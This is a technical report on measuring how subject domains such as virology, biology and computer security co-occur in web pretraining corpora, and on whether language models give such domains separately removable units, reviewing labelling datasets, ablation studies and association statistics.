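# How Knowledge Domains Co-occur in Web Training Text, and Whether Networks Give Them Separate Units

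## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models learn by predicting text, most of which comes from the public web. Few web pages cover only one subject. A page on a flu vaccine involves virology, biology and perhaps chemistry, while a page on a software flaw may involve none of them. Some subjects therefore appear together in the training text much more often than others. How far these patterns carry over into the trained network is disputed. The network might use separate parts for a subject that has its own pages, but shared parts for a subject that always appears alongside others.

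Virology is the hard case for separating knowledge domains within a network. If nearly every web page about viruses is also about biology, does anything in training push the network to give virology its own units? This matters because a domain held in its own units could be switched off without harming the others. A company could then give vaccine researchers the full model and everyone else the same model with the virology units off.

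Engineers can build such a switch on purpose. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a network a small extra module for each of four domains, including virology and cybersecurity. They then steered the training updates from labelled text into the matching module, a method called gradient routing. Removing a module took away much of that domain's ability and left the network's other abilities nearly intact. They warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. Ordinary training does not steer updates this way, so any separation it produces has to come from the text and the network's design.

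### Text, chunks and domains

Web-scale pretraining text consists of the crawled web pages a model trains on before developers adapt it for chat or other uses. It contains trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers outside the large companies mostly start from Common Crawl, a foundation's archive of web pages, and filter it. The filtered pages aren't labeled by topic, so projects such as *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) train classifiers to sort them.

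A document is one item in such a collection, usually one page. A chunk is a shorter stretch, for example 256 tokens. The choice between them can change whether two domains count as co-occurring. A long article on hospitals can cover viruses at the top and budgets at the bottom, so virology and economics share the document even though no chunk contains both.

In this report, "domain" means a subject area, such as virology or chemistry, and "URL domain" means the address of a website. A person or a classifier assigns a domain label to a stretch of text to mark it as belonging to a domain. Two domains co-occur when the same document or chunk has both labels.

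### Neurons, features and experts

A network turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Part of each layer applies a non-linear function to each number in a list separately, and each fixed position in that list is called a neuron. Many neurons stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

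A feature is a direction in the activations that represents a concept. A layer with only two neurons can be drawn as a sheet of paper, with one neuron giving the horizontal position and the other the vertical. A feature may be an arrow along one edge of the sheet, in which case it coincides with a neuron, or a slanted arrow, in which case both neurons carry some of it and neither is the feature. In a well-known example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They also found one for a knowledge domain, the brain sciences. Anthropic, which made the model, also lists a feature for immunology, a field close to virology.

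The usual explanation for why arrows slant is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five arrows on a flat sheet cannot all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature looks a little like its neighbours, an effect known as interference. The network can tolerate this because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

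Subjects do appear together on the web. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress lists of which words appear in a passage of real text and then restore them. To restore "Christmas", the network adds the word's own signal to a contribution from every other word present, and the size of each contribution depends on how much that word's direction overlaps with the direction for "Christmas". The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of one word helped to restore the other. Interference between words that occur together can therefore be useful, at least when the network has few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. If the same holds for subjects, the directions for virology and biology should also overlap.

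A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for finding features. It is a second, small network that converts the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the activations from that list. A penalty during training keeps most of the list at zero for any given token. Each entry has its own direction, and a researcher can name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers found the bridge feature this way. The largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million entries, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

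Some models are also divided into larger parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) has 128 experts and uses 8 at a time. Despite the name, an expert does not necessarily specialize in a field of knowledge. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found experts with narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, but not experts for whole fields such as biology. In the ordinary model that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison, tokens grouped by routing fell into classes such as prepositions and proper names.

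Dividing a network into parts does not by itself make the parts specialize. Béna and Goodman (2021) showed in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that two sub-networks that had to cooperate on a task took on different functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. Wang and colleagues added a rule that all tokens of a document must choose from one shared pool of experts. Because tokens in the same document usually come from the same domain, this produced groups of experts that matched topics such as health or US politics. The models with and without this rule trained on the same text, so co-occurrence alone cannot determine whether experts will divide by subject.

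### A separate direction is not a dedicated unit

A unit is any part of a network that one can examine or switch off alone, such as a neuron, an expert or an attention head (a part that moves information between tokens). A dedicated unit serves one domain, while a shared unit serves several. A network may well have a distinct direction for virology without having a single unit for it, and much loose talk about where a model stores its knowledge of biology comes from confusing directions with units.

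Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, give the clearest demonstration, using three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four broad subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A linear classifier using only the activations identified a question's subject correctly more than 85% of the time, so the activations do contain directions that distinguish the subjects. They then computed the share of each neuron's average activity that went to each subject. A neuron equally active on all four would have a 25% share for each. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for any subject.

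Armstrong and colleagues also silenced the 2% of neurons most selective for each subject. They measured the loss of accuracy on all four subjects and subtracted the loss from silencing an equal number of random neurons. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each silenced set and a column for each subject tested. Dedicated units would produce large numbers on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. For subjects, the average damage on the diagonal was at most 2.4 times the average off it. Armstrong and colleagues call this flat, which is a little strong, since a factor of two is some selectivity, but it is far from the pattern dedicated units would produce. The same procedure gave ratios from 37 to 595 for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

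Their explanation is that languages and code differ token by token, while questions on cell respiration and differential equations use much the same English, so training on either subject adjusts mostly the same weights. This is plausible, but the experiment compares finished models and does not vary the training text. It also does not settle the virology case, because the biomedical category includes both biology and chemistry, and virology has no category of its own.

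Newer evidence points partly the other way. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six mixture-of-experts models by how much they contribute on text from a given domain, and kept the top 6.25%. The sets from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74%. Sets from different domains overlapped by 15 to 24%, where chance would give about 6%. Each domain evidently has a largely repeatable set of neurons that contribute most, and these neurons are scattered across experts that also serve other domains.

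The two results conflict less than they appear to. Zhou and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter most to each domain, and the same neuron can matter greatly to both medicine and mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that are active for one subject and barely active for the others. The newer comparison also includes Chinese and code among its domains, where the older one found strong separation. Armstrong and colleagues' stricter criterion is the right one for a switch that must leave neighbouring domains unaffected.

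### Three meanings of "vary independently"

Two domains may get their own units if they vary independently in the text, but "vary independently" has at least three meanings, which lead to different predictions.

Calling two domains separate may mean that they are uncorrelated, so that knowing a page is about one doesn't help predict whether it is about the other. It may mean that each can appear without the other, however rarely. Or it may mean that each needs different computation, so that a network predicting the next word of a virology page does a different kind of work than it does on a biology page. The first two are facts about the text, and people often treat one as a stand-in for the other. Three pictures show why this is a mistake.

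Each domain can be drawn as a circle that encloses its pages. In the overlapping picture, the circles for chemistry and biology cross because many pages are about both, but each domain also has pages of its own. In the nested picture, a small circle for virology lies entirely inside a large one for biology. In the separate picture, virology and computer security are two small circles that don't touch. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 pages. Its last column is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which is 0 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they always agree.

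| Picture | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping: chemistry, biology | 80 | 20 | 120 | 780 | 0.50 |
| Nested: virology, biology | 10 | 0 | 190 | 800 | 0.20 |
| Separate: virology, security | 0 | 10 | 10 | 980 | −0.01 |

Virology never appears without biology, but the two have only a modest correlation because most biology pages are not about viruses. A rare domain inside a common one cannot score high on phi, even when the nesting is complete. Chemistry and biology have a much higher correlation, although each appears without the other. Ranking the pairs by correlation would therefore wrongly suggest that chemistry and biology are the pair least able to vary freely, when the pair with the missing combination is virology and biology.

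In the separate picture, each domain appears without the other and the correlation is almost zero, but no page is about both. Range independence requires every combination to occur, so it is slightly more demanding than the condition that each domain can appear alone. If both labels vary, a phi of exactly 0 guarantees that all four combinations occur, but phi can be close to 0 even when one is missing.

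The distinction between correlation and missing combinations matters because networks can respond to the two differently. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) report that removing extreme combinations from the data mixed the units far more than adding an equally strong correlation did. Their experiments used small networks under particular constraints, so the finding may not carry over to language models.

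Whether two domains use different computation is a separate question, which counting pages cannot answer. Armstrong and colleagues gave their models school mathematics problems written in plain English. Silencing the neurons selective for code lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing a random set of the same size. Silencing the neurons selective for English had a smaller effect in every model, and no effect in one of them. Although the problems are written in English, the computation they require is apparently closer to that for code.

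*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity by offering two possible reasons why the neurons whose activity predicts a false answer differ between domains. The domains' facts may be stored in different places, or the domains may require different reasoning. Code stands out under the second explanation, because reasoning through a program is unlike reasoning through prose. Virology and general biology, by contrast, have different facts but, as far as anyone can tell from the outside, require much the same reasoning. A network might therefore store some virology facts separately but process them with components it also uses for general biology.

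### From labelled text to a test in the network

The work has a natural order: label the text, measure co-occurrence, predict what the network will do, then test the network.

Labelling pages gives no evidence about a network's units, but the choice of labels can decide in advance which domains co-occur. If the classifier can give each page only one topic, no two topics ever co-occur. If the list of labels defines virology as a branch of biology, no page can count as virology without also counting as biology, whatever it contains. The labels therefore have to allow each domain to be present or absent independently, and the rule for what counts as biology must not mention viruses.

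Measurements should report the counts in all four cells, not just a correlation coefficient. A substantial number of pages that contain virology without biology, confirmed by a human reader, is evidence for dedicated units. If that cell is empty or contains only classifier errors, that is evidence against them. A high correlation with all four cells well filled is weaker evidence against them than an empty cell.

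The prediction has to be about units and made before the test. It should name the kind of unit and say how much performance on biology should drop when the virology units are removed. "The network will represent virology" is too weak, because a separate direction for virology would satisfy it, and nobody doubts that one exists. The natural guess is that nested domains share units if they need the same computation, and that domains have separate units if they appear apart in the text and need different computation. When the text suggests one outcome and the computation suggests the other, the prediction should be uncertain.

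Switching units off can test whether a network has dedicated units for virology. Silencing a small set would be evidence for them if it ruined performance on virology, harmed performance on biology only about as much as silencing random units does, and had the same effects on new text. Equal harm to both subjects would be evidence against them. A classifier that can detect virology from the activations is not evidence either way. Failing to find such a set is weaker evidence against dedicated units than it seems, because another way of choosing neurons might have found a better set, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge about their own search.

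When one domain is nested inside another, as virology is in biology, the biology test must also exclude pages about viruses, which still leaves plenty of pages. Otherwise, removing even perfectly dedicated virology units would lower the biology score. The reverse test, silencing the biology units and measuring the effect on virology, is much less informative. Every virology page is also a biology page, so we should expect the virology score to fall whether or not virology has units of its own.

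## Choosing the corpus, the stretch of text and the domain labels

Filling in the four cells for virology and biology requires first choosing a corpus, a length of text to count in, and a way to label each stretch of text by domain. All three choices affect the result.

### The corpus

Raw Common Crawl is the least selected option, but it is a poor guide to the text models are trained on. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Essential AI turned 101 crawls into a training set. The company started with 248.4 billion documents. Removing copies left 70.5 billion, keeping only English left 34.8 billion, and simple quality rules left 23.6 billion, less than a tenth of the original. A count on the raw crawl therefore counts mostly copies. If one health agency's page on influenza appears in the crawl forty times, it adds forty to the cell for virology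 with biology.

Even simple filtering rules affect some subjects more than others. In Essential AI's pipeline, a page that looks like mathematics or code skips several tests, including a limit on words without letters. This exemption presumably helps pages on software security more than pages on biological viruses.

Many developers also score pages with a trained classifier and keep the highest-scoring ones. According to *propella-1* (2026), the dominant method since 2024 has been the one used to build FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of web pages that score high for educational value. The method is appealing because models trained on FineWeb-Edu need only about an eighth as much text to match models trained on the next-best open dataset when tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

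Wettig and colleagues measured how quality filtering changes the mix of subjects. They sorted 200 billion tokens of lightly cleaned Common Crawl by topic and by format (the kind of page), then applied two quality filters. One was FineWeb-Edu's. The other was DCLM-fasttext, a small classifier that selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

| Share of the text (%) | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
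|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Academic writing (a format) | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

These shifts change correlations even if the filter doesn't select pages by how subjects combine. In the previous section's invented thousand pages, chemistry and biology had a phi of 0.50. If a filter keeps every page about either subject and a quarter of the rest, phi falls to 0.36, although a chemistry page is exactly as likely to be about biology as before. For virology and biology, phi falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the combination that had no pages still has none, because a filter only removes pages.

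But a filter can empty a cell that had pages in it. The pages most likely to discuss viruses without biology are perhaps travel notices, school closures and arguments about vaccine mandates. An educational filter probably drops these more often than lessons on how a virus enters a cell. This is a guess, but a result from Wettig and colleagues makes it plausible. They trained models on text with the same shares of topics and formats as the filtered sets, but picked pages at random within each topic and format. This recovered 84% of the filter's average gain on nine tests for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM-fasttext. The rest must come from which pages the filters keep within a topic and format, so reweighting the topics afterwards will not undo a filter's effect on co-occurrence.

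The other option is a curated mix, which a developer assembles from chosen sources, so each domain's share is partly the developer's decision. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), for example, drew roughly a million documents from each of six categories to build a library of concepts. In some curated sets, the selection rule even creates the co-occurrence. For a science corpus, Hojel and colleagues kept only documents whose two subject codes both fall in science, medicine, engineering or computing, which excludes a page about biology and politics. The rule suits their purpose of raising scores on science tests, but co-occurrence measured in this corpus would largely reflect the rule.

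The best corpus is the one the network trained on. If the developer has not released it, the next best option is to count domain co-occurrences in web text both before and after filtering for educational content. If text labeled virology but not biology is common in one version and very rare in the other, any prediction about the network depends on which version it trained on.

### The stretch of text

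Longer stretches of text contain more subjects. A document has a domain if any of its chunks does, so joining chunks can add domains but never remove them. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes 14.9 million documents from FineWeb-Edu in 95 million chunks, or about six chunks per document and 107 tokens per chunk. If two domains each appear in 2% of chunks, independently of each other and of what is in the other chunks, both appear in 0.04% of chunks. In documents of six chunks, each domain appears in about 11% and both appear in 1.3%, about thirty times as often. The correlation is zero in both cases, so the increase comes only from using longer stretches. On real pages, the chunks of a document have a common theme, and the correlation will often rise as well.

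The effect on the missing combination is more serious. Suppose 30% of the chunks about viruses contain no biology. If chunks were independent, fewer than one in a thousand documents made of six such chunks would contain no biology. Chunks from the same document are not independent, so the real drop is smaller, but virology without biology could still be common among chunks and rare among documents.

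Labeling single tokens does not help, because the label would really describe the text around the token. The word "cell" may belong to biology, to a prison or to a spreadsheet, and "the" belongs to no subject.

A language model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in its context, the stretch of text it can use at once. Hojel and colleagues trained their test models on sequences of 8,192 tokens, far longer than the average document in Monson's data, which has about 685. A paragraph of biology at the top of such a document can therefore influence how the network processes a paragraph of virology at the bottom, which is a reason to count by document. Developers usually pack several documents into one sequence, but counting across document boundaries would only add chance pairings.

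The case for using chunks seems stronger when the question is whether networks give domains separate units, because training and expert routing both work token by token. If many virology passages contain no biology, then training includes many predictions for which knowledge of viruses helps and general biology does not, even if biology appears elsewhere on the page. Those predictions could lead the network to give virology its own units.

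Labelling chunks also has practical advantages. Researchers can merge chunk labels into document labels but can't do the reverse. Monson and colleagues also found that language models asked to label whole documents tend to produce high-level summaries. And labellers often see only part of a long document. Hojel and colleagues, for example, cut any document above 30,000 characters to three samples, from the beginning, a random point in the middle, and the end. Their labels miss any subject that appears only in the rest, so they will undercount co-occurrence in long pages.

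Chunks should have the same length in every domain. In the 2025 Atlas, they end at about 150 tokens for general web text but at 256 for mathematics and code. Computer security and another domain might therefore co-occur more often than virology and biology merely because their chunks are longer.

### Four ways to label

A keyword list takes little computation to apply and is easy to inspect, but it works badly for these domains. "Virus", "worm" and "infection" are used in both computer security and biology, so an article on antivirus software would count as virology. Also, if "protein" is on both the virology and biology lists, every page containing it gets both labels. *ToReMi* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which a language model uses a text's keywords to pick one to three topics for it. The other keywords can show which sort of virus the text is about, though the model never reads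 the text itself.

Clustering doesn't need a list of subjects. A small model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning, and an algorithm groups documents whose embeddings are close. Wettig and colleagues made 24 clusters this way and compared them with their own topic and format labels using normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when one set of labels doesn't help predict the other and 1 when the two match perfectly. NMI was 0.46 with topic and 0.13 with format, so the clusters mostly follow subject matter. Using 576 clusters changed these figures by no more than 0.03. But the clusters have no names, there may be none for virology, and each document belongs to only one.

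WebOrganizer, the labelling system of Wettig and colleagues, uses trained classifiers instead. The team defined 24 topics and 24 formats, revising the definitions as they saw how a large language model applied them. A small language model then labelled a million pages, and a very large one labelled 80,000 more. The team used these labels to train two classifiers of 140 million parameters, one for topic and one for format, which were small enough to run on all 200 billion tokens. Each page gets one topic and one format, so a tutorial on web design might be labelled Software Development and Tutorial.

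The fourth way is to use a classifier that can assign several subjects to the same text. Two large public datasets, Essential-Web and FineWeb Atlas, have labels of this kind.

### Why one label per page hides co-occurrence

WebOrganizer instructs the labelling model to choose the most prominent topic when a page covers several, so the "both" cell is empty for every pair of topics.

When two labels can never overlap, the correlation between them (phi) depends only on how common each label is, and it becomes more negative as they become more common. If the shares in the table above are treated as shares of pages, Health and Science & Technology have a phi of −0.05 before filtering and −0.18 after FineWeb-Edu. The change comes from the sizes of the two topics, so it isn't evidence that the filter separates medical pages from scientific ones.

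For virology, the opposite error can also occur. If someone adds separate labels for virology and biology but still allows only one label per page, every page labelled virology is counted as a page without biology. The cell for virology without biology, which should hold the best evidence for dedicated units, then includes every page labelled virology, even those that discuss biology.

The labelling model's probabilities do not solve the problem. WebOrganizer's model gives each topic a probability, and these add up to 1, so a page might get 50% each for health and science either because it is plainly about both or because it is too vague to tell which one it is about.

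WebOrganizer's best-known statistic on this subject is an NMI of about 0.10 between topic and format, from which Wettig and colleagues conclude that the two are close to independent. Knowing a page's subject is therefore little help in guessing whether it is a tutorial or a news report, but this is not evidence that subjects are independent of one another. Hojel and colleagues report average NMI values below 0.10 for Essential-Web, which are not evidence of that either. Those values compare subject with properties such as page type and depth of reasoning, using only the main label for each.

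WebOrganizer's topics are in any case too broad for the virology question. Biology and chemistry both fall under Science & Technology and medicine under Health, so a page on viruses could get either label. Wettig and colleagues suggest finer topics and multiple labels as future work.

### Datasets with several labels

Each of the 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web has a primary subject code and, where a second subject fits, a secondary one. The codes come from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey system that libraries use. Each added digit narrows the subject, from science (5) to mathematics (51) to algebra (512).

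Two subject labels per page are better than one but still too few. Four domains can be present or absent in sixteen combinations, and a two-label limit excludes the five that need three or more labels. The limit also distorts the most important count, the number of pages with virology but no biology. A page that explains how a virus copies itself inside a cell, and then how doctors treat the infection, may get one label for viruses and one for medicine, so it would be counted as virology without biology.

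A library scheme can also create the opposite error. Such schemes generally file viruses under microorganisms, and microorganisms under the life sciences. If every code under the life sciences counts as biology, virology is nested within biology by definition. But libraries shelve viral diseases under medicine, so the same rule would count a page about measles as containing no biology.

FineWeb Atlas, the dataset that Monson describes, is much smaller, with 10 billion tokens, but it labels chunks. It has 16,790 concepts, from NASCAR to hepatitis C. Each chunk has an average of 14.7 concept labels, of which 5.7 concern its content. Most of the others describe tone or the type of document. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 84% of chunks, so a study of subjects should use only the content labels.

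| | WebOrganizer | Essential-Web | FineWeb Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl | 24 trillion tokens of Common Crawl | 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu |
| Labelled stretch | Document | Document | Chunk |
| Subjects per stretch | Exactly one | One or two | About 5.7 on average |

FineWeb Atlas also includes a table of how many chunks each pair of concepts shares. According to its documentation, *FineWeb Atlas (v0)*, the table's diagonal holds the number of chunks with each concept. With these counts and the total number of chunks, all four cells of a two-by-two table for any two concepts can be filled in by subtraction.

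The table is not enough for whole domains. Virology would be a group of many concepts, including hepatitis C, and adding up the table would count a chunk twice if it contained two of them. It is safer to go back to the individual chunks, mark each as virology if it has at least one concept from the group, do the same for biology, and then count. Each concept has a position in a subject hierarchy, but if that hierarchy puts viruses under biology, using it to form the groups brings back the library problem.

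A subtler risk is that some labels may co-occur because of how they were generated. For the 2025 Atlas, Monson and colleagues had a language model write tags that run from broad to narrow, such as "mythology" followed by "mesopotamian-mythology". A model following that pattern would write "biology" before "virology" whether or not the passage contained any other biology. FineWeb Atlas comes from an improved version of the same pipeline, so its labels may follow the same pattern. One pair Monson mentions, Christianity and religion, shares about 2.2 million chunks. Christianity is a religion, so that overlap follows from the meaning of the words, and we can learn little about the web from it.

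Separate yes-or-no classifiers avoid most of these problems. Common Crawl's *GneissWeb Annotations Examples* (2026) describes scores of this type, which rate each page for medical, scientific, technological and educational content. A page can score high on all four or on none. This format is right, but the categories are too broad for virology.

### How well the labels were checked

The developers of all three datasets checked their labels, but none of the checks was designed for co-occurrence.

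Wettig and colleagues compared their small classifier with the large model it imitates. The two chose the same topic for 93.5% of pages, and for 87.1% in the topic where they agreed least. These figures cover only the 86% of pages where the large model gave one topic a probability of at least 75%. The excluded pages presumably include many that are about several topics, which are the pages of interest here.

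For Essential-Web, Hojel and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. On 2,017 random documents, their classifier's average kappa with two large commercial models was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject code, 0.81 for two digits and 0.63 for three. But they counted two annotations as agreeing if they shared any label, so "virology, biology" would agree fully with "virology". The kappa is therefore almost no evidence about whether the second label is right, and co-occurrence depends on that label.

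Hojel and colleagues also asked six people to label 1,150 documents for subject, page type, reasoning depth and educational level. The average kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a language model. They take this as support for using language models as the reference. It equally suggests that the labels are hard to apply consistently, though the figures mix subject with vaguer qualities such as reasoning depth.

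In a more concrete test on websites of known content, their classifier assigned a mathematics code to 97.6% of the documents from 42 mathematics sites. They ran the same test for programming code, but not for biology, chemistry or medicine.

For both versions of Atlas, the developers had a language model rate each label from 1 to 5 and counted 2 or higher as success, meaning that the concept is at least minimally present. In the 2025 version, about 97% of content labels passed. This standard is too low here, because a passing mention of cells would be enough for a virology chunk to count as biology. The model also rated only labels that the system had assigned, so the ratings don't measure how often the system missed one. Labels for rare concepts are noisier, according to the FineWeb Atlas documentation, and virology is probably one of the rarer domains.

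Small error rates matter a great deal when the true count is zero. In a version of the earlier nested example with a million pages, 10,000 are on virology, all of them also on biology, and 800,000 are on neither. If the biology classifier misses 5% of the virology pages, 500 of them appear to have no biology. If the virology classifier wrongly marks one in a thousand of the pages on neither subject, that adds 800 more. About 12% of the pages labelled virology would then seem to lack biology, even though every page that is actually on virology is also on biology.

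### A recommended choice for virology

For the virology question, the best choice is 256-token chunks of the network's training text, each with separate yes-or-no labels for virology, biology, chemistry and computer security. Each chunk should keep its document's identifier so that the labels can also be counted by document.

A large language model can label a sample, answering one question at a time so that one answer doesn't influence another. A small classifier with four independent outputs can then learn from that sample and label the rest, much as in WebOrganizer. Rare domains need extra examples. If one chunk in a hundred is about viruses, a random sample of 80,000 has only about 800 of them. Essential-Web's subject codes are a quick way to find more, but these extra chunks must be left out of the final counts because they would inflate virology's share.

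The label definitions need as much thought as the classifier. The biology label should require some content about living things beyond the virus itself, such as cells, genes or immune responses. Virology should have two definitions. The loose one covers any discussion of a virus or viral disease, and the strict one requires an explanation of how viruses work. News of an outbreak usually meets only the loose definition. Virology may well appear often without biology under the loose definition and almost never under the strict one. In that case, the strict result is the relevant one for anyone hoping to switch off dangerous expertise, since they are not trying to remove outbreak news.

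FineWeb Atlas is good enough for a first look because it is already divided into chunks with several labels each. Wherever the labels come from, someone who knows virology should read a few hundred of the chunks marked as virology without biology before anyone treats that cell as filled. They should also read a sample of chunks the virology classifier rejected, because it may most often miss virology passages that contain no biology.

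## Calculating how strongly two domains co-occur

Once every document has a yes-or-no label for virology and another for biology, we can count the documents with each of the four combinations of labels in a contingency table. These counts are harder to summarize, because the usual statistics give very different impressions of them. The following table uses invented counts for a million documents, but the arithmetic works the same way for chunks.

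| | Biology | No biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No virology | 19,100 | 979,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Biology makes up 2% of the corpus. If the two labels were unrelated, about 20 of the virology documents (2%) would also be on biology, instead of 900. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact distribution of such chance overlaps when the totals are fixed. For these totals its standard deviation is 4.4, so 900 is about 199 standard deviations above the mean. In a corpus this large, even a weak link between two subjects would pass a significance test, so passing one is almost no evidence of a strong link.

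### Eight numbers from one table

The measures below all use the same counts. The last column shows their values if the 100 exceptions also covered biology, so that virology never appeared without it.

| Measure | Calculation | With 100 exceptions | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of virology documents on biology | both ÷ virology | 90% | 100% |
| Share of biology documents on virology | both ÷ biology | 4.5% | 5% |
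| Lift | both ÷ number expected by chance | 45 | 50 |
| PMI | base-2 logarithm of lift | 5.5 bits | 5.6 bits |
| NPMI | PMI ÷ its value if the labels always appeared together | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Phi | correlation of the two labels | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Jaccard index | both ÷ either | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| NMI | shared information ÷ average entropy | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Lift is 900 divided by 20, or 45. It also equals the 90% share divided by biology's 2% share of the corpus, so it can't exceed 50 here. If biology made up 20% of the corpus, lift would be only 5 even if the other domain fell entirely within biology. A high lift may therefore mean only that both domains are rare.

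Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of lift, so each additional bit means that lift doubles. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) brought it into the study of word pairs. PMI favours rare pairs. If two labels each occur once in a million documents, and in the same document, their PMI is 19.9 bits, even though the only evidence is a single page. *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association* counters this bias by giving less weight to pairs that involve rare words. That correction suits a study of vocabulary but not this analysis, because the rare domain is the one of interest here.

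Normalized PMI (NPMI) divides PMI by the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of documents with both labels, which is 10.1 bits in the example. Wettig and colleagues used it to find topics that appear unusually often in particular page formats, such as software development in documentation. NPMI reaches 1 only if the two labels always appear together, so a small domain nested in a large one scores well below 1. NPMI is still biased towards rare pairs, since the two labels that appear only on the same single page score 1.

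The phi coefficient is the difference between the observed share of documents with both labels (0.0009) and the share expected by chance (0.00002), divided by √[v(1 − v) × b(1 − b)], where v and b are the shares of documents on virology and biology. Here, phi is 0.00088 ÷ 0.00443, or 0.20. In *Measuring Dependence between Events*, Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) show that v and b limit how high phi can be, here to a maximum of 0.22. They argue that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, rather than how strongly they depend on each other.

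Their example is the Leicester smallpox epidemic of 1892–93, in which 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died but only 2 of 199 vaccinated ones. Phi is only 0.23 for the epidemic. Cole's coefficient, which for positive associations is phi divided by its ceiling, is 0.83 for the epidemic and 0.90 for virology and biology. It equals 1 whenever one domain never appears without the other, so it is much better than phi for detecting a missing combination. Yule's Q, which Pohle and colleagues also approve of, is less useful here because it is 0.996 for virology and biology and would still be 0.96 if half the virology documents had no biology.

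Very different pairs of domains can also have the same phi. Two domains of 20,000 documents each, with 4,320 in common, have a phi of 0.20 as well. In that pair, 78% of each domain's documents do not contain the other domain, compared with 10% of the virology documents in the example.

The Jaccard index is low because its denominator includes the 19,100 biology documents that are not about viruses. Its value under chance also depends on how common the domains are. Two unrelated domains that each cover 80% of documents have a Jaccard index of 0.67, far above the 0.045 of virology and biology. Mainali and colleagues show that this dependence can reverse a scientific conclusion. A study of plants on 16 Italian islands used the index and found, contrary to ecological theory, that communities changed less over time on more isolated islands. When Mainali and colleagues reanalyzed the data with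 the logarithm of the odds ratio, the result agreed with the theory.

The odds ratio divides the odds that a virology document is on biology by the same odds for all other documents. In the example, these odds are 9 to 1 and about 1 to 51, and the odds ratio is 462. Yule's Q is the odds ratio on a different scale, so the odds ratio also gets very high well before every virology document is on biology.

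Normalized mutual information (NMI) uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a label is. The biology label has an entropy of 0.141 bits and the virology label 0.011, and knowing either one removes 0.0046 bits of uncertainty about the other. Dividing that reduction by the average of the two entropies gives an NMI of 0.06. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, favour dividing by only one of the entropies, partly because one label can determine another without the reverse being true, as a person's city determines their country.

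In the example, the biology label removes 41% of the uncertainty about virology, while the virology label removes only 3% of the uncertainty about biology. These percentages are more informative than 0.06, but they still don't reliably show whether one domain is nested within the other. Even if virology never appeared without biology, the 41% would rise only to 50%, because most biology documents would still not be about viruses.

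### Which numbers to report

Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2004), in *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, note that such measures can conflict, and advise choosing one by the properties the application needs. Here the measure has to show whether one domain ever appears without the other. The corpora in the last two columns of the table differ in this respect, yet lift, PMI, NPMI, phi, Jaccard and NMI barely change between them. All six are symmetric, meaning that swapping the two domains leaves the value unchanged, and most are small when one domain is rare.

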